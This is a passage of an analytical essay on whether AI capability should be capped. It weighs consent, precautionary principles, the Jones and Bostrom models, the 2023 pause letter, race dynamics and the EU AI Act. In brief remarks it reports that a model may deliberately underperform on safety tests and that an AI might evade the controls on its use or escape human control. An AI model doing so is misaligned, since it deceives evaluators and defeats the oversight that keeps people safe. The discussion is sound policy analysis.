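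The second premise is plainly true, since no AI company has asked the world's population for consent, but it is less clear what follows from it. In medicine, each patient can refuse an operation. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has pointed out that this doesn't extend to projects that affect everybody. If every person had a veto, no such project could go ahead, and if some people had none, they would lose the right to opt out that informed consent requires in medicine. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

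A majority vote gives a decision some legitimacy, even though the minority hasn't consented. If companies need public consent to take a risk with everyone's life, a government probably also needs it before closing off treatments for decades. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 10% risk from AI. That patient could take the risk of an experimental drug alone, but accepting the risk from this kind of AI would impose it on everyone else, so the consent of those willing to take it isn't enough.

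So the lack of consent is a strong objection to what companies do now, but it doesn't require a ceiling. If an informed public voted to go ahead, the objection would be much weaker, even though the risk would be the same.

### When use restrictions are not enough

The third premise is strong for open-weight models, whose safeguards an attacker can remove, and for an AI that pursues its own goals and is clever enough to get around the controls on its use. It is weaker when a developer keeps a model on its own servers and the danger comes only from users.

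Häggström also objects that developers choose their safeguards after measuring how dangerous a model is, but can't test every situation in which it will be used. Models have also shown new abilities months after their release. And because a model may underperform on purpose, testers would already have to know that it wasn't deceiving them, which is one of the things the tests should establish. He calls this reasoning largely circular.

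Häggström may overstate the difficulty. A tester can sometimes detect hidden abilities by retraining the model or examining its internal workings, without relying on its honesty. If he is right, however, the problem affects capability limits as well as safeguards, because a regulator who can't trust the tests can't tell whether a model is below the ceiling. The regulator could set the ceiling well below the dangerous level, or use training compute as a proxy, but either would rule out more harmless capability than a limit based on reliable tests.

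The third premise is therefore true of some systems and unproven for others. It is a fairly good reason to stop at a certain level of capability until somebody has adequate safeguards, but it would justify a permanent ceiling only if it were true of every safeguard that anyone might invent.

### How small a risk is small enough

The argument is most likely to prove too much at premise 4. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a probability of harm can be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If any probability counts, nobody may drive a car or light a stove. Häggström makes the same point by noting that crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. A duty that forbids all of this is useless, so the duty must permit risks below some threshold.

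One way round the problem is to let people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Nozick took this possibility seriously, and motor insurance works more or less this way. But after human extinction no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Hansson's own solution is that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads. AI might meet this condition if its benefits were large and widely shared. At present, though, a few companies decide how much risk to take, and nothing guarantees the rest of the world a share of the benefits.

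According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2% probability of human extinction for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson calls such a limit a "Faust parameter", and he argues that much else threatens humanity and that AI might save it. Häggström declines to name his own figure. He calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one product. But he is wary of relying on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything.

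A risk threshold for each model would also fail if developers used it repeatedly. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The limit has to apply to the total risk from all developers over some period, which no developer can manage by looking only at its own product. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should be a ceiling. Developers could also divide up a risk budget or meet a safety standard that becomes stricter as releases accumulate.

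### Precaution for catastrophes

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because precautions carry risks too. Banning a pesticide may reduce poisoning but increase hunger. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid both the pesticide and the ban. A ceiling on AI capabilities has the same problem if it would delay medicines or defences against other dangers.

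The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to certain catastrophes. He adapted John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what that option secures, and the other options could end in disaster. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, which excludes far-fetched catastrophes. The pesticide usually fails these conditions, because people can estimate the risks and care about the harvest.

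Advanced AI meets the conditions about probability and disaster fairly well. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may not mind much if living standards rise more slowly, but someone with Alzheimer's disease will care a great deal about a cure, which the cautious option does not guarantee. Whether Gardiner's principle supports a ceiling therefore depends on what AI would provide.

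A precautionary principle need not lead to a ban, even where it applies. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence is good for a species' survival, asks the people who want to build human-level AI to show that the risks are manageable, but says explicitly that this does not entail prohibition. Such a rule sets a conditional limit and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

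### What a year of delay would have to achieve

The cost of a delay depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. About 60 million of the world's 8.1 billion people die each year, which roughly matches Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. Suppose that AI would prevent every one of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives, and extinction would cost 8.1 billion. For people now alive, the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

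60 million ÷ 8.1 billion ≈ 0.74 percentage points.

A delay that reduced the risk from 10% to 9% would save 81 million expected lives and be worth its cost. A delay that reduced it only to 9.5% would save about 40 million and would not. (This slightly overstates the cost of delay, because some of the people who die during it would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the loss is 6 million lives and the break-even point falls to about 0.074 percentage points. Even a tenth is probably too high for the early years. Bostrom himself expects that medical breakthroughs from systems just short of human-level AI would be slow to reduce deaths, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach people around the world.

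Counting lives also leaves out how much longer each person would have lived. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took at least forty years from the average person, the break-even point for preventing every death would be at most a quarter of 0.74 percentage points, or about 0.19.

Long delays are harder to justify than short ones. If AI would prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7% of the people now alive, so it can't be worthwhile for them if the initial risk of extinction is 5%, even if the delay removes that risk. A permanent ceiling would deny all of them the chance of a much longer life, so on this calculation it could be worthwhile for them only if extinction were otherwise nearly certain.

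The result changes if future people count. Bostrom has estimated, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth. If extinction means losing all of them, a one-year delay that results in 60 million deaths breaks even when it reduces the risk by 6 in a billion, and almost any useful delay would meet that threshold. Critics may reply that preventing someone from existing does not harm them, so non-maleficence, which is about harm to someone, supports this calculation less than a general duty to bring about good outcomes does. Häggström finds longtermist arguments plausible but considers them a detour, since people now alive already have enough to lose.

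### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against economic growth. Jones is an economist at Stanford University, and the paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024) the following year. In his simple model, running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by g per year and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep running it as long as

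δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States he puts a year of life at about 250,000 dollars and yearly consumption at about 40,000 dollars per person, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because each year of life is better and extra money matters less.

Jones sets growth at 10% a year, five times the American average. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, society should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57% and the total risk is 4%. But if the risk is 2% a year, society should not start. Jones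 says he made up both rates of risk, and the result depends heavily on them.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers what happens if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

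| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one because, as Jones says, they are "in the same units" as extinction, since both are about years of life. Gardiner's condition about gains therefore holds if AI mainly makes people richer, because they have little to gain compared with what they risk, and precaution is then reasonable. The condition fails if AI greatly extends their lives.

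One of Jones's results seems to contradict the calculation about future people. If AI only increases consumption, giving the future more weight makes society more cautious. For γ = 2, the acceptable risk from a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. The apparent contradiction arises because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If society can wait and adopt a safer AI later, nearly all those future people get the longer lives anyway. His result therefore counts against a permanent ceiling but hardly against a delay.

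Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. An extension of his model, *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), considers such pauses. A programming error affected its original results on pauses, and a 2025 correction found that a pause was optimal in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the risk of launching AI against the dangers of waiting, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks.

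The model also rests on a moral assumption. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* points out that a single planner makes the decision to maximise total welfare. Such a planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones concedes that many people would disagree. The planner doesn't need anyone's consent, and counts a death caused by AI the same as a death from an illness that AI would have cured.

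### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's paper is about timing and considers only people now alive. He thinks the choice about AI is like that of a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His first calculation ignores timing. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, x would have to be below one third.

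He then allows for waiting. People have a constant yearly death rate m₀ before launch and a lower rate m₁ afterwards, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. His formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

The limit is about 19% with his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and safety research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the limit rises to about 69%, because waiting reduces the risk very little.

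The death rate of 1/40 overstates the harm of short delays. It gives the right average lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most deaths come late in life. With the actual rate of about 0.74%, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the limit falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to roughly a decade. Bostrom's model is then much less favourable to an early launch, though it still doesn't support a permanent ceiling.

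He supports a longer delay if people value the distant future less or dislike gambling with their lives, but a shorter one if life after superintelligence is much better than life now or if society gives extra weight to the worst off. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if superintelligence comes early. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after human-level AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. So he favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing human-level AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

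In another version, developers test the system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. The best plan is then a rule for responding to evidence, without a fixed launch date. This comes close to a conditional limit on deployment. Bostrom says that permitting such AI only when it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a moratorium, though the standards would be hard to specify. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

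Häggström replies that Bostrom leaves out most of what matters. The paper leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. It also leaves out what people want, and Häggström thinks few people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Nor does it mention consent, an omission he calls shockingly elitist. Bostrom had partly anticipated the complaint about future generations in a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns that judging what is best overall would require considering other important factors. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he tells a similar critic that he doesn't endorse its viewpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

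That is a fair defence of the research, but the surgery comparison still has a serious flaw. A surgeon operates on one consenting patient, whereas the operation in Bostrom's comparison would be on everyone at once, including healthy children and people who have refused.

### What non-maleficence adds

A comparison of harms and benefits can support a delay without any special duty not to harm. It does so if AI would prevent few deaths, if waiting reduces the risk quickly, or if the comparison counts future people.

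The duty matters in closer cases, because it gives extra weight to the deaths that developers would cause. If causing a death counts as twice as bad as failing to prevent one, the break-even point for a one-year delay falls from 0.74 to 0.37 percentage points. No one has shown that two is the right weight, and it should be smaller for a government that blocks a treatment than for a company that decides not to develop one.

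The duty to do no harm also restricts how people may add up benefits. A programme that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 42. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a programme, but we can't explain what is wrong with it by calculating life expectancy alone. Someone who believes in a duty not to harm can say that the survivors' extra centuries don't compensate the people who died. Gambling with everyone's life is less bad, because everyone has a chance of benefiting, but those who refused the gamble have a similar complaint if it goes wrong.

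A duty of due care also changes who has to provide the evidence. In a cost-benefit analysis, an unknown risk is an uncertain number, but under this duty, not knowing the risk counts against the people who create it. A developer who can't say whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 10% has a reason to stop and find out, even if the expected benefits look large.

These arguments support a conditional limit better than a fixed ceiling. A dangerous AI is objectionable because it exposes people to an unreasonable risk, and this objection weakens as the risk falls or the public agrees to it. A fixed ceiling might still be the better rule if developers and regulators are bad at judging their own safeguards, since it leaves them less to judge. But that case for a ceiling rests on distrust of the people who would apply the conditions, and the duty to do no harm doesn't establish that they would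 judge badly.

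## The 2023 call for a pause and the dispute over whether restraint works

Six years after Principle 19 warned people not to assume that AI has an upper limit, the organisation behind it asked developers to impose one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, eight days earlier.

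The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly. They said that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care required by the Asilomar principles, and that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast their training compute grew, and said that this point had come.

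During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The six-month halt was a fixed ceiling. The signatories also wanted a conditional limit with no end date, under which powerful systems would be developed only once people were confident that the risks were manageable. They didn't specify what should happen if the six months ended before the protocols were ready.

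Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signatories included Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list now has 31,810 names, though in the first days it included some people who had never signed. In its answers to critics, the institute wrote that AI systems were growing more powerful and that "we don't know their upper bound". It used this point as part of an argument for a limit, though in 2017 the point had been advice about forecasting.

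### A limit named after a product

Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). The Future of Life Institute answered that training compute was a good proxy for power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. But it gave no figure, and OpenAI had stopped explaining how its products worked, so a rival developer could not have known for certain whether its next model exceeded the threshold.

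Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has since estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even with that number, compute soon stops being a reliable measure of capability. Epoch's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scores 133 and used less than a sixth as much compute as GPT-4. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 and used little more than a quarter as much. A ceiling at GPT-4's level of compute would have allowed both models, even though a ceiling at its level of capability would have ruled them out. The difference hardly matters over six months, but it would matter a great deal if the pause were extended.

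Setting the limit at GPT-4 also meant it would affect OpenAI first. A blog post titled *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that the pause would freeze OpenAI's position while other companies, some of which employed signatories, caught up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that the letter was not about one company and that Musk had no role in drafting it. Whatever the motives, any limit set at the level of the best existing model restricts the leader most, since the others still have room to improve.

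No leading developer adopted the pause. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google in the first days. Larger training runs followed. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the same year he signed the letter. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 with about 24 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, though it marks the estimate as speculative.

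### Present harms

The first source cited in the letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four rejected the letter in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought it distracted people from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it suggests that the machine, rather than the people who build it, is responsible for what it does. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce.

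A halt on new training would have done almost nothing about these harms, since it would have left every existing system running. The Future of Life Institute replied that it was concerned about them too, and that systems of any capability can cause them. Concern about these harms is compatible in principle with concern about more capable systems, though Dan Weld's earlier worry about limited attention applies here too. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous, because it can already influence people's decisions. If she is right, a ceiling at GPT-4's level would be too high to remove the gravest risks, but that is no reason to let capability rise further.

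In the DAIR statement, these critics agreed with the signatories that the race towards larger models was not a "preordained path". They attributed it to decisions driven by profit. If they are right, companies could decide differently, or governments could make them.

### Lost benefits

Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the pause in a conversation that April, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. Ng argued that stopping work on models better than GPT-4 would do harm because they would help many people, for instance in education and healthcare. He also doubted that six months would make any difference to safety if human-level AI was 30 or 50 years away. But a six-month delay in the benefits would also be small over 50 years.

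LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, since nobody can design seat belts before there are cars. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people fixed these faults as they found them. AI developers could likewise try a product on a small scale and withdraw it if it did real harm.

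This works well when the first harm is small, visible and reversible, but less well for an open-weight model, which its developer can't recall, or for a system that does damage inside the developer's own network before anyone decides to sell it. LeCun also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research. If that's right, his defence of research doesn't obviously cover the training runs the letter was about.

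Ng accepted that some research needs containment. He approved of the precautions that scientists took with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, because a new pathogen might escape and be very hard to bring back under control. But he did not put AI research in that category, because he thought it implausible that an AI system could escape human control "for decades or maybe centuries". His forecast is the sort of strong assumption that principle 19 warned against. In the same conversation, LeCun had no doubt that machines would surpass people in every domain within the next few decades.

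### Belrose's case against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed the pause on safety grounds, arguing in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that it would weaken safety research, cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and drive work to less careful places.

Her first argument is that researchers learn to make AI behave by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would restrict them to models no better than GPT-4, which she thought already behaved about as well as it could. She says that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced theories that mostly failed.

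Even so, researchers could still have learned more from GPT-4. Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number in them, but reading the numbers is different from understanding them. One reader replied that existing methods could not distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that would behave well only in situations like those in its training. Researchers could have worked on that problem for much longer than six months without a larger model. Belrose's argument is stronger against a pause of ten or twenty years, and it fits Bostrom's advice to save most of the delay until the system in question exists.

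Belrose also distinguishes the ideal pause, which would bind every country able to build powerful AI, from the one governments would probably adopt. She thinks a treaty binding all those countries is very unlikely, because each could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. She also fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. If only some Western countries paused, she expects careless researchers to move elsewhere, illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad, and other governments to try to get ahead.

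Supporters replied that they were asking for the better version of a pause. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim that a halt to large training runs should come through a multilateral agreement. The essay *Pause For Thought* describes a more modest plan, in which a country pauses only until it has a regulator and then pressures countries that won't cooperate, for example by refusing to sell them chips. In a reply to critics, Belrose pointed out that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't ensure that an agreement will follow, and asked whether a pause without one would be worse than no pause. The answer depends largely on how much capabilities would jump after the pause and how quickly others would catch up.

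### Overhang

An overhang is unused hardware or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose that better chips and bigger budgets would let developers multiply their training compute by five each year. With no halt, the largest training run grows from 1 unit to 5 after one year and 25 after two, and people can study the 5-unit model before anyone builds the 25-unit one. If a two-year halt stops training but not the accumulation of hardware, the next run can go straight from 1 unit to 25. That is no larger than it would have been without the halt, but nobody has studied a model in between. After a six-month halt, the next run could be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the last.

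The 25-fold figure assumes, first, that developers keep buying hardware as fast as before. According to Belrose's figures, which cover hardware alone, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 every two years. The remaining factor of about 14 has to come from higher spending, and investors have less reason to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to use for training. Developers would still need chips to run existing models for customers, so the true factor probably lies between 1.7 and 25.

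A second assumption is that the pause ends all at once. A regulator could instead allow a fivefold increase, wait for test results, and then allow another. Belrose agrees that a gradual end would reduce the overhang, but she expects politicians to end the pause hastily, particularly if other countries are catching up.

The size of the jump also depends on how much extra compute improves ability. Belrose notes that each further improvement takes disproportionately more compute, which is one of her reasons for expecting gradual progress without a pause. For the same reason, a 25-fold increase in compute produces a much smaller increase in ability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and their scores are 147 and 126. That 21-point gap is between two and three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It partly reflects two years of better methods, and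 the jump after a halt would also include better methods if small-scale research continued. A jump of this size is large enough to make the old tests and safeguards unreliable, but it doesn't suggest a leap from GPT-4 to superintelligence.

Finally, a halt can also cover hardware. Belrose observes that most proposals, including the 2023 letter, leave it out because the same chips have many other uses and a ban on developing them would be politically difficult. But a government could prevent a stockpile without stopping chip research, by limiting how many advanced AI chips anyone may install in large data centres. Some overhang would remain, because better chip designs would be ready to use when the halt ended. Somebody would also have to inspect the data centres, and inspection is the main practical problem for a permanent cap too.

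### The race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives a mathematical model of why developers might take risks that none of them wants. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

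A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the cost are equal:

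s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The risk increases when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones cut precautions to compensate. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the team in second place, so a close race is dangerous however able the teams are. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

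| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams generally mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

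The model explains why developers might ignore a request to slow down even if they all fear a disaster, but it also supports agreements between them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, and they suggest teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. They think secrecy about capabilities can make a race safer but may also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. A verifiable pause like the one the letter requested would face this problem, since an inspector who checks a company's training runs also learns how far the company has progressed.

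In the model, if one of five teams leaves the race, with e = 1 and no information, the risk falls from 60% to 50% because the remaining four compete less fiercely. This doesn't support the common claim that careless developers will win if careful ones stop. But the model can't properly test that claim, since all its teams have the same attitude to risk and differ only in capability. If the team that left was unusually careful, the risk could rise instead.

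Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out differences in how hostile teams are to each other, uncertainty about how safe a system is, and the way a race unfolds gradually. The model has no regulator, and safety never helps a team win, although customers may prefer an AI that does what they ask. It doesn't include waiting either, so it can't show what a six-month pause would achieve.

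### How long one side can hold back

The lag between the best models and their imitators roughly indicates how much time a partial halt would gain. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

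If every developer of closed models had stopped that spring while open-model developers continued at the same pace, an open-weight model would have matched the best closed models by about autumn. The real delay could be longer. Edwards and Emberson warn that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed laboratories don't always release their best systems. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the lag may have shrunk since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes that summer as a breakout period for open models, which became able to do many of the coding tasks that had made closed models profitable.

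It is also uncertain whether the followers would keep up their pace without leaders to follow. They can learn from the leaders' publications and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, and catching up is usually easier than going first. The lag measures how long followers take to reach a level that someone else has shown to be possible, not how quickly they would then go beyond it.

A single company that stopped would achieve less. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each released a model that scores between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, and the differences are smaller than the margin of error. If one of the four had stopped, it would have avoided causing harm itself, which matters for non-maleficence, but it would hardly have delayed progress at the frontier. A halt by all four might have delayed it by several months, which is long enough to repair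 known security flaws but probably not to solve the problem of controlling very capable AI.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

The best-known counterexample to the claim that restraint is hopeless because nobody can stop a useful technology comes from molecular biology. In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University proposed to put genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects human gut bacteria. Other scientists worried about what might escape. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences committee under Berg published a letter in 1974 that asked researchers to stop recombinant-DNA experiments until the hazards were better understood. This led to the field's first voluntary moratorium.

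In February 1975, 140 scientists met at Asilomar to decide how to end the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended that the research resume behind physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria that can't survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health made these recommendations conditions for funding in 1976. The moratorium ended because the scientists had found safeguards they trusted, so it is a precedent for a conditional limit, not a permanent one.

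The Future of Life Institute cited this case in defence of its letter, but the situations differ. The biologists stopped particular experiments and knew roughly what containment would look like, whereas AI developers have no agreed equivalent that would make a very capable model safe. The biologists were also few, mostly worked in publicly funded laboratories, and depended on an agency that could withdraw their grants. The leading AI developers are companies whose investors expect them to compete.

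Berg himself thought this decisive. Blue and Hogan quote his 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for self-regulation of this kind. Participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000 had already concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial interests. Blue and Hogan add that the model was undemocratic from the start, because it let experts decide which risks counted and kept the public out.

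Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gave other examples of restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She argued that people have often slowed or given up technologies that looked valuable, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a contribution to the same debate as Belrose's, Matthew Barnett distinguishes moratoriums that are soon lifted from those that become indefinite bans. He puts the 1974 moratorium in the first group, along with the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He thinks an indefinite ban on AI would be much worse than a short pause, and he worries that people who campaign for a short pause may get an indefinite ban.

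These cases show that people can restrain a useful technology, though not always completely. Scientists and ethicists met in 2015 to discuss how to edit human embryos responsibly, and three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway. That violation did limited harm, but a single violation of a ban on dangerous AI might defeat the ban's purpose.

Most of the restrained technologies also had substitutes, as nuclear power does in coal, or gave a country little advantage over its rivals. Belrose expects AI to be more useful in war than chemical or even nuclear weapons, and she compares the race for it to the race for the atomic bomb, which the major powers built as fast as they could. The Future of Life Institute says that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. Governments would have a selfish reason to stop if they believed that, just as the biologists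 had one when they feared infecting themselves and their neighbours. But a government that expects to control the system has a reason to hurry, and a voluntary pause gives it no reason to doubt that it can.

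## The capability threshold in the EU AI Act

Unlike a voluntary pause, a law can bind every company that sells in a market. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models cross a capability threshold. Whether the threshold also limits capability depends on what a developer must do when it can't fulfil those duties.

### From uses to capabilities

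The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by risk, which depended mainly on what people would use them for. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the proposal's classes as unacceptable, high and limited risk. Software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but similar software that recommends films would not.

The unacceptable practices listed in Article 5 of the Act include social scoring, manipulative techniques, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These bans restrict use. A company may still build and sell a language model that could give every citizen a score, but it is an offence to market or use a system for scoring people.

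This approach didn't suit general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on them. The classification rule is numbered 52a in an interim version of the text, preserved in Algolia's *Article 52a*, apparently because the drafters had to fit it between existing articles.

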